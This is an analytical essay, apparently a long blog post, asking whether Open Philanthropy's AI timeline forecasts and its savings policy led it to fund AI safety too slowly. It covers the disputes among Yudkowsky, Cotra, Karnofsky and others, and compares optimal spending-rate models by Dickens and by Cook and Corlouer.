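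The Oxford exercise is the best evidence against the part of the charge that concerns Oxford. Toby Ord, who ran it, asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves of their probabilities over time, without seeing one another's. The middle of the eight medians was 2034, then 17 years away, and Ord's own median was the same. However, these staff did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, published in 2020, was 10%, which is exactly Yudkowsky's threshold, so the exercise is evidence against his charge about timelines but not his charge about danger.

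Private beliefs may have differed from published ones. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this quiet. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. This account is one person's memory after seven years. It gives no names and no dates for the forecasts, and nobody else can check it. If it is accurate, the speakers wanted silence because they feared encouraging a race, not because they feared looking foolish, as Yudkowsky suspects.

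Cotra's 2020 report was much more elaborate than anything before it. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and projected how much computation a developer could afford each year. Transformative AI becomes feasible when a developer can afford the required amount. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

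Cotra considered six hypotheses about the amount of computation required. The lowest started from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest from the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution. Their medians ran from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ operations, so the date depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives to each hypothesis. The resulting probabilities, which Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, were therefore spread over a wide range of dates, and they included a 10% chance by 2031, which was then 11 years away.

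Yudkowsky attacked the biological anchors report in 2021. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he treated it as a tool for informing timelines, not as a comprehensive forecast. But *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique by outside readers, found that six of the nine pieces in his public summary of the evidence were Open Philanthropy's own analyses. Outside experts had reviewed them, but Karnofsky admitted in Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* that no robust expert consensus supported even the estimate of "at least 10% by 2036".

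Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, all three of Open Philanthropy's forecasters had either moved towards Yudkowsky's position or publicly taken one nearer to his. Cotra's new median of 2040 was only 18 years away. Carlsmith's estimate had at least doubled. Karnofsky made his remark about takeover in August, and he indicated in his reply to Yudkowsky that it reflected his view for most of the period. It is therefore hard to argue that, by mid-2022 at least, Open Philanthropy was committed to "AI in median >30 years" and a risk below 10%.

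### What insiders replied

Two of the people who replied to Yudkowsky conceded part of his case. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy had helped to launch, had some inside knowledge and agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin, but thought this summary left out a great deal of detail. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the Oxford effective altruists, thought that Yudkowsky overstated things but had the direction right, and saw the reports as honest attempts to work the question out in public.

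Most of the disagreement was about whether those views influenced the funding. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group funded by Open Philanthropy, said his sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding went to work aimed at worlds with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky describes. Many Open Philanthropy staff believed they lived in such a world, and many also thought such worlds were easier to influence, so a grantmaker could give them extra weight without thinking them the most likely. If AI is 50 years away, other people will have decades to prepare for it, and a grant made now matters less.

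Shlegeris added that he had thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk of an AI takeover silly, and that most of the people working on these grants put the risk higher. In lukeprog's quick takes, Muehlhauser also denied that the staff had a single institutional view, and said his own had been grim since 2010. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He recalled that in 2017 some of their close advisers expected it within 10 to 20 years. His own timelines were longer then, and he now thinks they were wrong.

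Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent significant time in those years asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, or five, or three, and whether it was doing the most important of those things. He also rejected the idea that a bad forecast proves a bad decision. A trader, he argued, can decide well whether to buy or sell and how to hedge without working out the full range of future prices. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was "plenty to motivate urgent action".

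Open Philanthropy also had a forecast that it had not yet published. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* built on Cotra's framework and added the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, which made its timelines significantly shorter. An engineer who had worked on the model confirmed that Davidson had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. This is evidence against the suspicion, which the report's publication two months after ChatGPT might raise, that Open Philanthropy had waited until short timelines were respectable. Epoch AI, a research group, coded the model and ran its simulations, so people outside Open Philanthropy also knew about the work. But the spreadsheet's existence doesn't show that it influenced grants, and doesn't by itself meet Yudkowsky's test.

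Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He expected that if a funder told researchers that AI was probably many years off and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but offered to pay for some papers just in case, the researchers would notice what the funder wanted to hear and the papers would do more harm than good. Shlegeris, a former researcher at the Berkeley centre, called this a poor description of Open Philanthropy's staff. He recalled that one of them had once refused to reveal a belief so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it. By this stage Yudkowsky was mainly disputing whether the influence of short timelines on grants did any good, rather than whether it existed.

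The replies are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are memories from late 2025, when short timelines had become respectable, and mostly come from people with ties to Open Philanthropy. Nobody sorted the grants by the timelines behind them. The early strategy of funding academic research, new institutions and the training of future experts looks better suited to a world where advanced AI was 15 or 20 years away than to one where it was five. But documents from the time do support the replies on the main point. In 2016, nine years before the replies, Karnofsky argued for prioritizing AI because it might arrive early. Yudkowsky seems roughly right about the central estimate Open Philanthropy published in 2020, and probably wrong that this estimate controlled its funding.

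### Could the funders have known better?

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, did worse. In a large tournament in 2022, a group of them expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, according to a reply to Yudkowsky. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that someone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, pointed out elsewhere that the tournament's figures implied almost no growth in spending. Using these figures in Cotra's model would have produced much longer timelines.

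Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters had sensed which way Open Philanthropy wanted them to disagree. If they had been trying to please it, they would more likely have moved towards its forecasts than further away. Yudkowsky accepted that he should think somewhat worse of superforecasters as a result. As another example, he said that they gave AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but a reader found that the true figure was at least 5%. AI systems did reach gold-medal standard that year. Steinhardt, who had used Open Philanthropy's money to commission separate forecasts, reported that nearly everyone had underestimated AI's progress on a set of mathematics problems, although the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise.

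Open Philanthropy's forecasts were good compared with those of most people who made any, though poor by Yudkowsky's standard. Yudkowsky's record is hard to compare because he avoided giving dates and says his position was "I don't know". One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from a bet Yudkowsky made in 2017 and a remark in December 2022, both partly jokes. Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had made comparably specific forecasts in the right direction, and credited one, Daniel Kokotajlo.

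Ord's exercise weakens that excuse. It shows that in 2017 a group of researchers close to Open Philanthropy had already written down specific dates, and that six of the eight medians were 2035 or earlier. The researchers apparently did not publish these forecasts, and Karnofsky may never have seen them, though his organisation was in a better position than almost anyone to ask.

Kokotajlo thought Cotra's report was the best work anyone had done on AI timelines, and he built his own work on it. When he changed the numbers he disagreed with in her spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. But Yudkowsky argued that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the date comes from the forecaster's intuition rather than the model. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right, since a forecaster can learn from a model and still rely on judgement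 for the final date.

The largest mistake in the report was about algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Cotra assumed that every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, better algorithms would halve the computation needed to get the same result. Alexander found in his retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year. At that rate, the computation needed falls to a third each year, or about 240-fold over five years, compared with three- to sixfold on Cotra's assumptions.

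Her report cited a study of image-recognition models in which the requirement had halved every 16 months. If she had used that rate, she would have forecast a roughly 13-fold fall in five years, which is faster than she assumed but still far too slow. Because the data she cited supported shorter timelines, though nothing like the true rate, her error seems to me partly avoidable, and a more ordinary failing than the one Yudkowsky alleges.

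### What this does to the charge of inconsistency

Yudkowsky's critique and the charge that Open Philanthropy ignored its own forecasts are in tension. If a 30-year median controlled Open Philanthropy's decisions, a slow start followed fairly naturally from that forecast, and the forecast was the mistake. If Shlegeris, MacAskill and Karnofsky are right, its beliefs were better than its most famous report suggests, but then it can't defend slow spending by saying it expected to have 30 years. If the story about 2018 is true, slow spending is even harder to defend, because the funders' advisers would have had reasons for urgency that outside critics couldn't see.

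Some of the replies are about what funders spent money on, not how quickly they spent it. A funder can choose every grant with an early arrival of AI in mind and still make few grants. Even if Shlegeris's claim is correct, it shows only that Open Philanthropy aimed the money it did spend at the right scenarios.

Even the long median is only a limited excuse, because Karnofsky said a 10% chance was enough for urgent action, and he doesn't use it as an excuse. He recalled pressure to treat the amount of money given away as something to maximise, and wrote that he doesn't wish Open Philanthropy had had more of that attitude, even supposing that human-level AI is now only a year away. His defence of the pace therefore has to depend on what the extra grants would have achieved, and it would be no stronger or weaker if his timelines had been ten years shorter.

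### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Alexander judged that the premises of Cotra's report were impressively correct and its conclusion about 20 years too late. Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI above 50% by about 2031, and Cotra has written that her timelines have become substantially shorter again. Some of the boldest forecasters, however, have lengthened their timelines. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in April 2025. By January 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's to early 2032.

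AI has advanced quickly since then. It now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, a feedback that Davidson's model included and Cotra's left out. Forecasts still differ widely. Digg reported that in November 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. The same month, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

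The answer also depends on what the forecasts were about. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would raise the growth of the world economy to 20% or 30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. Nothing like that has happened yet. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, still thinks a median of about 2050 is reasonable for that event, and his own is around 2045. Most of the recent forecasts are for something less, such as AI that can do most of what people can do, and 2052 looks very late for that. If Erdil's date turns out to be right for both kinds of AI, the date in Cotra's 2020 report will have been 12 years too late and the middle Oxford estimate six years too early.

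## The case for saving money, and what models of the best spending rate say

A funder that expects transformative AI within decades and fears it can still save most of its money for now, if the money will do more good later. Its investments will grow in the meantime, and its staff will learn which grants work. Research on dangerous AI may also go much better once such AI exists to study. Open Philanthropy relied on the first two arguments from the start, but it applied them to its giving as a whole and said little about AI in particular.

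### Open Philanthropy's reasons for waiting

In 2014 Good Ventures gave about $23 million on the advice of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and hoped to reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year at its peak. Karnofsky (2015), in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, agreed that this was much less than ideal and gave reasons to speed up. Good done early can compound, because people who get help can go on to help others. Early grants help promising fields grow. Opportunities may get worse as the world becomes richer and other philanthropists arrive. A funder that saves now will later have to give away enormous sums in a single year, when each extra dollar may do less.

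Open Philanthropy staff can test a borderline grant by asking whether it is better than the last grant they will recommend in some future year of peak giving. If it is, saving the money is a mistake. Karnofsky doubted that the borderline grants of the time would often pass this test. By the peak years, Open Philanthropy would have more staff, who would know their fields better. It could also fall back on GiveDirectly, a fast-growing charity that gives cash to very poor people.

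So he put hiring and choosing causes ahead of making grants. He expected this to mean "a few extra years" of giving less than Open Philanthropy could have given, and he didn't think such a short delay would do much harm to the fields it might fund. He promised to reconsider if giving didn't rise sharply within a year or two.

Under this policy, according to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Open Philanthropy would recommend grants worth up to 5% of the available capital each year, and the percentage would rise as its staff grew. US law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% a year, so this would be a fairly low rate for a major foundation. (The rule hardly applied to Tuna and Moskovitz, who held most of the money personally.) They might also expect to earn about 5% a year on their investments after inflation, so giving that much would keep their capital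 roughly constant. Within that limit, Open Philanthropy would back a grant it had investigated if the grant looked clearly better than giving the same money to very poor people.

A year later, saving looked better still. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, compared grants with the "last dollar", meaning the money that Open Philanthropy will give away when its capital is nearly gone. A dollar saved today in effect adds to that final spending. He imagined four ways in which the last dollar might turn out to be five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities:

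- Open Philanthropy might come to care much more about people in the far future.
- It might come to care much more about animals.
- An outstanding cause, such as AI or pandemics, might need billions of dollars.
- Something might turn up that nobody had thought of.

Karnofsky gave each of the four scenarios an independent 10% chance, so the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the last dollar saved would then do five times as much good as a dollar given today, its expected value is 1.7 times as high, and saving is better even if that dollar is worthless in every other case. Karnofsky called the numbers very rough and his conclusion tentative and unstable.

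This is an argument for saving money instead of giving it to global health. It is a much weaker argument for delaying AI safety grants, since one reason to save was that AI grants might need the money later. Karnofsky wrote that he had not yet seen many opportunities to give in AI, that this could easily change, and that his staff were trying to change it, so he was not turning down good AI grants to earn interest.

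The 5% ceiling also wasn't what kept giving low. Open Philanthropy expected to complete investigations of over $100 million worth of grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015, and Karnofsky described this as well short of the budget. If the available capital was close to the $8 billion that Forbes estimated for Moskovitz, the ceiling was about $400 million and giving was a little over 1% of capital. The patient policy, as its supporters wrote it, allowed several times as much giving as took place, so the rest of the shortfall must have come from something else, such as a lack of staff or good grants.

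### Why later research might be worth more

The boldest claim in favour of waiting is in a 2023 forum comment under the post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which said that most of the safety community's work was "10x+ less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe". The commenter was almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The post argues with him by name, and a reader of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes the same passage as "Paul's argument".

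Christiano was writing about the speed of AI progress, not about philanthropy. He thought faster progress now would lead to somewhat slower progress later, giving the world more time with systems advanced enough to be worth studying. But a patient funder could use his claim to argue for saving. If research becomes ten times as valuable over 15 years, its value rises by about 17% a year. Few investments grow that fast, and a funder could gain from waiting even if it kept its money in cash.

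Christiano limited his claim to "most" work, though, and added that the average gap was smaller, presumably because a minority of early work is unusually good. A funder that can identify that minority has much less reason to wait. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that he would one day conclude that really good safety work had not begun until there were systems in which people could study the risks directly. This fits Berger's later explanation of why the returns to technical research rose.

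Cotra has since made a more specific case for keeping a reserve. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, she said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries. She said AI might do the same research better than most grantees within a few years, and that most of the money should then go to paying AI companies to use their models, or to renting chips. She expects this shift to matter most at "crunch time", when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research and the world may have as little as a year before systems become uncontrollable. Wiblin suggested that Open Philanthropy's best plan might be to have billions of dollars saved for that moment, and Cotra agreed.

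She also described how the plan could fail. The leading company might keep its best models to itself. The price of computing might soar, although a funder could protect itself by owning chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia. Grants at Open Philanthropy usually pass through two to four layers of approval, a process poorly suited to spending a billion dollars quickly. If AI went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks, there would be no time to spend anything.

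Cotra also said that "we absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all", and gave stockpiles of protective equipment as an example of work that takes too long to leave until then. Her argument supports keeping some money in reserve, but not spending the rest slowly. A funder with $10 billion could set aside half for crunch time and spend the other half over ten years, at $500 million a year. Open Philanthropy spent far less than that on AI safety in every year before 2023.

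A funder that saves a large reserve may also end up spending it alongside many others. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for applicants to Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance in the next several years. An extra dollar does less good once that much money arrives, so the most valuable dollars are those spent before then. Few people could have been confident in 2016 that so much money would come, but Karnofsky had already named the arrival of other philanthropists as a reason to give sooner.

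### Work that has to start early

Whether funders should wait depends largely on what the money buys. Ord (2014) made this point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. He was writing about people's work rather than money, but most grants pay for that work.

Ord argued that we are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade making a particular kind of AI safe may later find that it was the wrong kind, that AI was not the main danger, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same work would be worth more closer to the danger. Other work is worth more when done early. Learning that a movement is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before it has gone far. Skills are best learned at the start of a career because they last throughout it. People recruited early have time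 to recruit others. Some research has stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last point, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He had no data, but he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both estimates use the same measure, the two kinds of work differ in value by a factor of a hundred.

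In the essay, Ord also compared saving with building the movement. He reckoned that an hour's earnings, put in the stock market, would buy about two hours of work in two or three decades, while an hour spent building the movement could well produce a hundred. Even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, movement building would have been a much better investment than shares. But he warned that fast growth could dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to collapse, so not everyone who spends quickly would get the hundredfold return.

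A commenter in 2014 thought Ord had drawn the line too sharply. The commenter argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who do interesting research attract other researchers, while those who only talk about it attract talkers. Ord had made a similar concession, that some early research is worth funding because it gives the subject academic respectability or shows which problems are real.

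More recent writers, considering shorter timelines, have drawn much the same line between work to do early and work that can wait. *You should delay engineering heavy research* includes influencing policy debates and introducing new research agendas in the work that cannot wait, because ideas take time to spread. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time. The philosopher William MacAskill favours saving some money for the period of fastest AI progress, but he thinks the best use of money is often to spend it now in ways that let funders give more, and faster, when that period comes. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that ordinary donations already do this, since giving now creates more opportunities to give within one to five years.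 *We need unhobbled donors* adds that organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

Field-building was central to Open Philanthropy's early strategy, so Ord's account mostly supports the kind of work it chose before 2023, but not how much it spent. If field-building was worth so much more than shares, the 5% return on savings was no reason to hold back from it, though a shortage of people worth training would have been.

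### What a forecast implies about the pace

How soon AI might arrive affects the value of saving in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, given that it has not arrived yet, and that money becomes useless when it does. If *p* is the chance of arrival within *T* years, the yearly rate of arrival *h* is

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

Each year, a saver gains the return on investments and loses *h*, the chance that the money comes too late. The table shows what a dollar saved for 15 years is worth on average if the annual return is 5%, which GiveWell assumed in 2015, or 8.5%, an estimate of the long-run return on American shares.

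| Forecast | Yearly rate of arrival | $1 saved for 15 years at 5% | $1 saved for 15 years at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 20 years | 0.5% | $1.92 | $3.14 |
| Median 30 years away | 2.3% | $1.47 | $2.40 |
| Median 15 years away | 4.6% | $1.04 | $1.70 |

A 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years lowers a saver's expected return by only about half a percentage point a year, a tenth of a 5% return. At that return, saving loses money on average only if the median arrival date is less than about 14 years away. So critics need more than Karnofsky's 2016 forecast to show that funders should have spent fast.

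However, it is unrealistic to assume that the annual chance of transformative AI is constant. If the chance is 10% over 20 years, a constant annual rate puts the median arrival date more than 130 years away, and Karnofsky had offered 10% only as a minimum. Cotra's 2020 forecast implies an annual chance of about 1% until 2031 and 2.8% from then to 2052. An annual chance that starts low and rises favours saving at first and spending more as the danger approaches.

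To justify fast spending, the critics need a further claim about what money buys. Ord suggested that money spent on people can grow faster than money in shares. Another possible claim is that spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns. Suppose that doubling a year's spending buys only 1.23 times as much research, the assumption in one of the models below. Then spending $10 million a year for ten years buys about five times as much research as spending $100 million in a single year. A funder that believes this should not leave most of its spending to the end, even if it is sure the end is far off.

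Money may also matter most if AI arrives early, as many of Open Philanthropy's staff reportedly believed. If a dollar does ten times as much good when AI arrives within 20 years, a 10% chance of that should get slightly more weight than the 90% chance that AI arrives later. None of these claims follows from a forecast of when AI will arrive, and someone whose median estimate is 30 years could hold all of them.

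The actual return on waiting depended heavily on when the funder stopped waiting. Moskovitz's fortune is estimated to have grown by about 17% a year from 2015 to 2021, which was luck that a cautious funder could not have counted on. He held on to the shares after 2021, and by about 2023 his fortune had lost around two-thirds of that gain, reducing its growth since 2015 to only about 5% a year. That figure is after his donations but before inflation, so it is close to what GiveWell had assumed.

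### Dickens's model

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens used a mathematical model to test the intuition that short timelines call for fast spending. In the model, a group of donors with a fixed amount of capital decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. At some unknown date, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans. If the donors haven't paid for enough research by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, all goes well and they can spend whatever is left on other good things.

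The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough. Dickens gave both a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail, so the time until AGI or the amount of research needed may be many times the median. He set the value of the money left over to its logarithm. The donors therefore have to balance a better chance of survival against having more to spend if they survive.

If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is 100 years away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that if AGI has still not arrived. Dickens therefore found that shorter timelines do call for faster spending, as intuition suggests, but that the effect was modest, since the best rate never rose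 above 5%.

Dickens called this a toy model, and its most important assumption is the value of leftover money. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, so the donors cared only about survival. They spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions spent everything at a certain point. Dickens dropped that version because a funder that can buy only one thing will obviously buy a lot of it. Open Philanthropy had many other causes, which is a reason to prefer the later version. But someone who thinks human extinction would be incomparably worse than having less to give to other causes will find the earlier version closer to the truth.

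The model also assumes that donors can turn money into research instantly and on any scale. One reader objected that the field was short of people rather than money, and that Open Philanthropy's saving rate depended on whether it could find good projects, not on its timelines. Dickens adapted the model to workers, who can either do research or recruit and train others. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that training increased its labour by 20% a year, and that the median date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, but the result is an extreme version of Ord's advice.

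Dickens guessed that the best rate was more likely than not higher than the rate at which longtermist funders were then spending, so he didn't treat his 3% figure as a defence of their spending rate.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022, a few weeks before FTX collapsed, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Research includes knowledge and trained researchers. Influence means some control over how people develop AI, whether through personal contacts or laws.

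The funder's money *M* grows at a rate *r* and falls with spending on research, *x*<sub>R</sub>, and on influence, *x*<sub>I</sub>:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

Spending adds to the stocks of research *R* and influence *I*, and both stocks fade. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the equations are

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c(t)\,x_I^{0.2}\,I^{0.3} - 0.25I$$

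The exponents on spending, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, produce the diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget gives 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget gives 1.15 times as much new influence. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, which is why *I* also appears in the middle of its own equation. Influence fades faster than research, with a half-life of under three years compared with 23.

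The factor *c*(*t*) falls as competitors for influence arrive. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much. But influence fades so fast in the model that only about a sixth of what a funder bought in 2015 would have been left by 2022. A dollar spent in 2022 would therefore have given the funder more influence that year than a dollar spent in 2015. A funder that accepts these guesses has more reason to spend early on training researchers than on lobbying.

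Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*. They can partly replace each other, but a funder with plenty of one and none of the other is badly prepared. The chance that all goes well if AGI arrives is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

At low levels of preparedness, a little more hardly helps. In the middle, around *S*<sub>0</sub>, the curve is steep and each addition helps a great deal, and beyond that it flattens again. The constant *l* sets how steep the middle is. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises the chance of success over all possible dates:

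$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the funder's forecast of when AGI will arrive. The last factor discounts the future by 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe could make the work pointless.

The funder starts with $4 billion. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the movement's donors had about $32 billion in total and assumed that around 15% of it was for AI. The money grows by 20% a year at first, which was their estimate of how fast the movement's capital had grown since 2015, and the growth rate then falls towards 8.5%. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

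In nearly every case, the best schedule was to spend much faster than funders did. The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year up to 2030, the dollar value of that share of the initial $4 billion, and how much higher the chance of success is than with constant spending of 4% a year. The three difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately.

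| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%, $1 billion, gain of 38% | 18%, $720 million, gain of 18% | 15%, $600 million, gain of 12% |
| Medium | 30%, $1.2 billion, gain of 39% | 12%, $480 million, gain of 15% | 10%, $400 million, gain of 12% |
| Hard | 35%, $1.4 billion, gain of 12% | 8%, $320 million, gain of 6% | 5% to 6.5%, $200 to $260 million, gain of 1.6% |

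Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year, which would be $120 million. They divided the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021 by a sixth of its $17.8 billion, assuming that at least a sixth was for AI. The same spending was under 0.5% of the whole $17.8 billion.

The gains are relative, so they look larger than they are. The discounted chance of success in the model's default run was about 32%, so a gain of 15% means about four percentage points. That would be an enormous benefit if the danger is human extinction, but the model can't reliably measure such a small difference when its inputs are guesses. In the hard case with a median of 2050, a funder that stayed at 4% lost almost nothing.

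If AGI is probably near, a harder safety problem calls for faster spending, because savings have no time to grow. A harder problem calls for slower spending if AGI is probably far away, because the funder does best by saving enough to reach the steep part of the curve later. The model therefore still supports saving, but mainly for people who expect AGI late and think that making it safe will be very hard.

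Cook later ran a version that replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for spending schedules that did well across many random draws. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, or $160 million to $240 million on $4 billion. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. Cook warned that these results came from few samples. They are still more useful for judging real funders, who did not know when AGI would come or how hard the problem was either. They suggest that funders should have spent perhaps one and a half to two times as much as they did. The headline figure of 35% applies only to a funder who was confident that AGI would come by about 2030 and that the problem was hard.

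Cook and Corlouer also tried an alternative model that separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the best plan was to use up no more than about 3% of the growing stock each year on direct work. This is consistent with their main result, because paying to train people counts as spending in the main model and as saving in the alternative.

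### Why the two models disagree

Dickens's best spending rate was never above 5%, while Cook and Corlouer's was hardly ever below it. The largest cause of this difference is probably how they valued leftover money. Cook and Corlouer gave it no value. Dickens's earlier draft did the same, and its best spending rate was also much higher. Diminishing returns also contribute to the difference. Dickens's donors can wait because they lose nothing by buying a lot of research at once, but Cook and Corlouer's funder gets less for its money that way and has to spread its spending out.

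The percentages are also shares of different sums. Cook and Corlouer's 5% to 35% is a share of the $4 billion already set aside for AI, which is about an eighth of the movement's wealth. As a share of all that wealth, it is roughly 0.6% to 4%. Dickens's donors can spend what they save on other good causes after AGI arrives, so their capital is arguably more like a whole fortune than a sum set aside for AI. If so, the two models give nearly the same spending rates, and the main question is how much of a fortune its owner has set aside for AI, which neither model estimates.

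Cook and Corlouer's high rates also depend on their growth assumption. A funder whose capital grows by 20% a year can spend 18% and still get richer. More than half of the wealth in their estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who lost it when FTX collapsed the following month. Without his money, the movement's capital had grown by only about 6% a year since 2015. Cook and Corlouer had tested slower growth, down to 5% a year, and found that the best rate fell but stayed above both the growth rate and what funders were spending. Their conclusion that funders should spend faster therefore still holds without his money, though the higher percentages probably don't.

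The $4 billion starting sum may be less wrong than it looks. Cook and Corlouer used the Forbes figure for Moskovitz's wealth, which he has said was far too low, and that underestimate makes up for much of the money that Bankman-Fried turned out not to have. The starting sum matters because a poorer funder should spend a smaller share. With a tenth of the money, the best plan was to save until there was enough to make a real difference.

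One reader, who models the timing of giving as a game between donors, thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it must consider how others will respond, and may reach a different answer. The same reader found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One was that the value of money spent in a final emergency seemed to depend on whether it was counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no emergency spending, so this error does not affect them. But it does cast doubt on a result that would otherwise support Cotra's case for a reserve. In that result, being able to spend 10% of the money in a final six months raised the chance of success by 36%, though even then the best plan was to spend faster beforehand.

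Neither Dickens nor Cook and Corlouer ran their models for 2016, but a rough calculation for that year depends heavily on how much of Moskovitz's $8 billion is counted as available for AI. With a median timeline of around 2050, Dickens's rate is about 3% a year. That would have been $240 million if the whole fortune is counted, or $40 million if only a sixth is, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for AI. Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to October 2016 came to $7.5 million, far less than either figure. The following year they passed $30 million, close to the lower figure, almost entirely because of the grant to OpenAI. The models therefore support the view that spending was too slow in 2016, but they clearly support it for later years only if Moskovitz should have set aside more than a sixth of his fortune for AI.

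All of these figures assume that funders could have found more research to pay for. Another reader of Cook and Corlouer's work thought that lowering standards enough to spend at their rates would clearly be a terrible idea, and so looked for a mistake in the model. One possibility was that lavish spending would give the movement a bad name, and another was that funders were already paying for every project that seemed worth having. The equations assume that an extra dollar always buys a little more research, however much the funder has already spent, which would be false if funders had run out of good projects.

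## The defence that there was too little to fund and too few people to judge it

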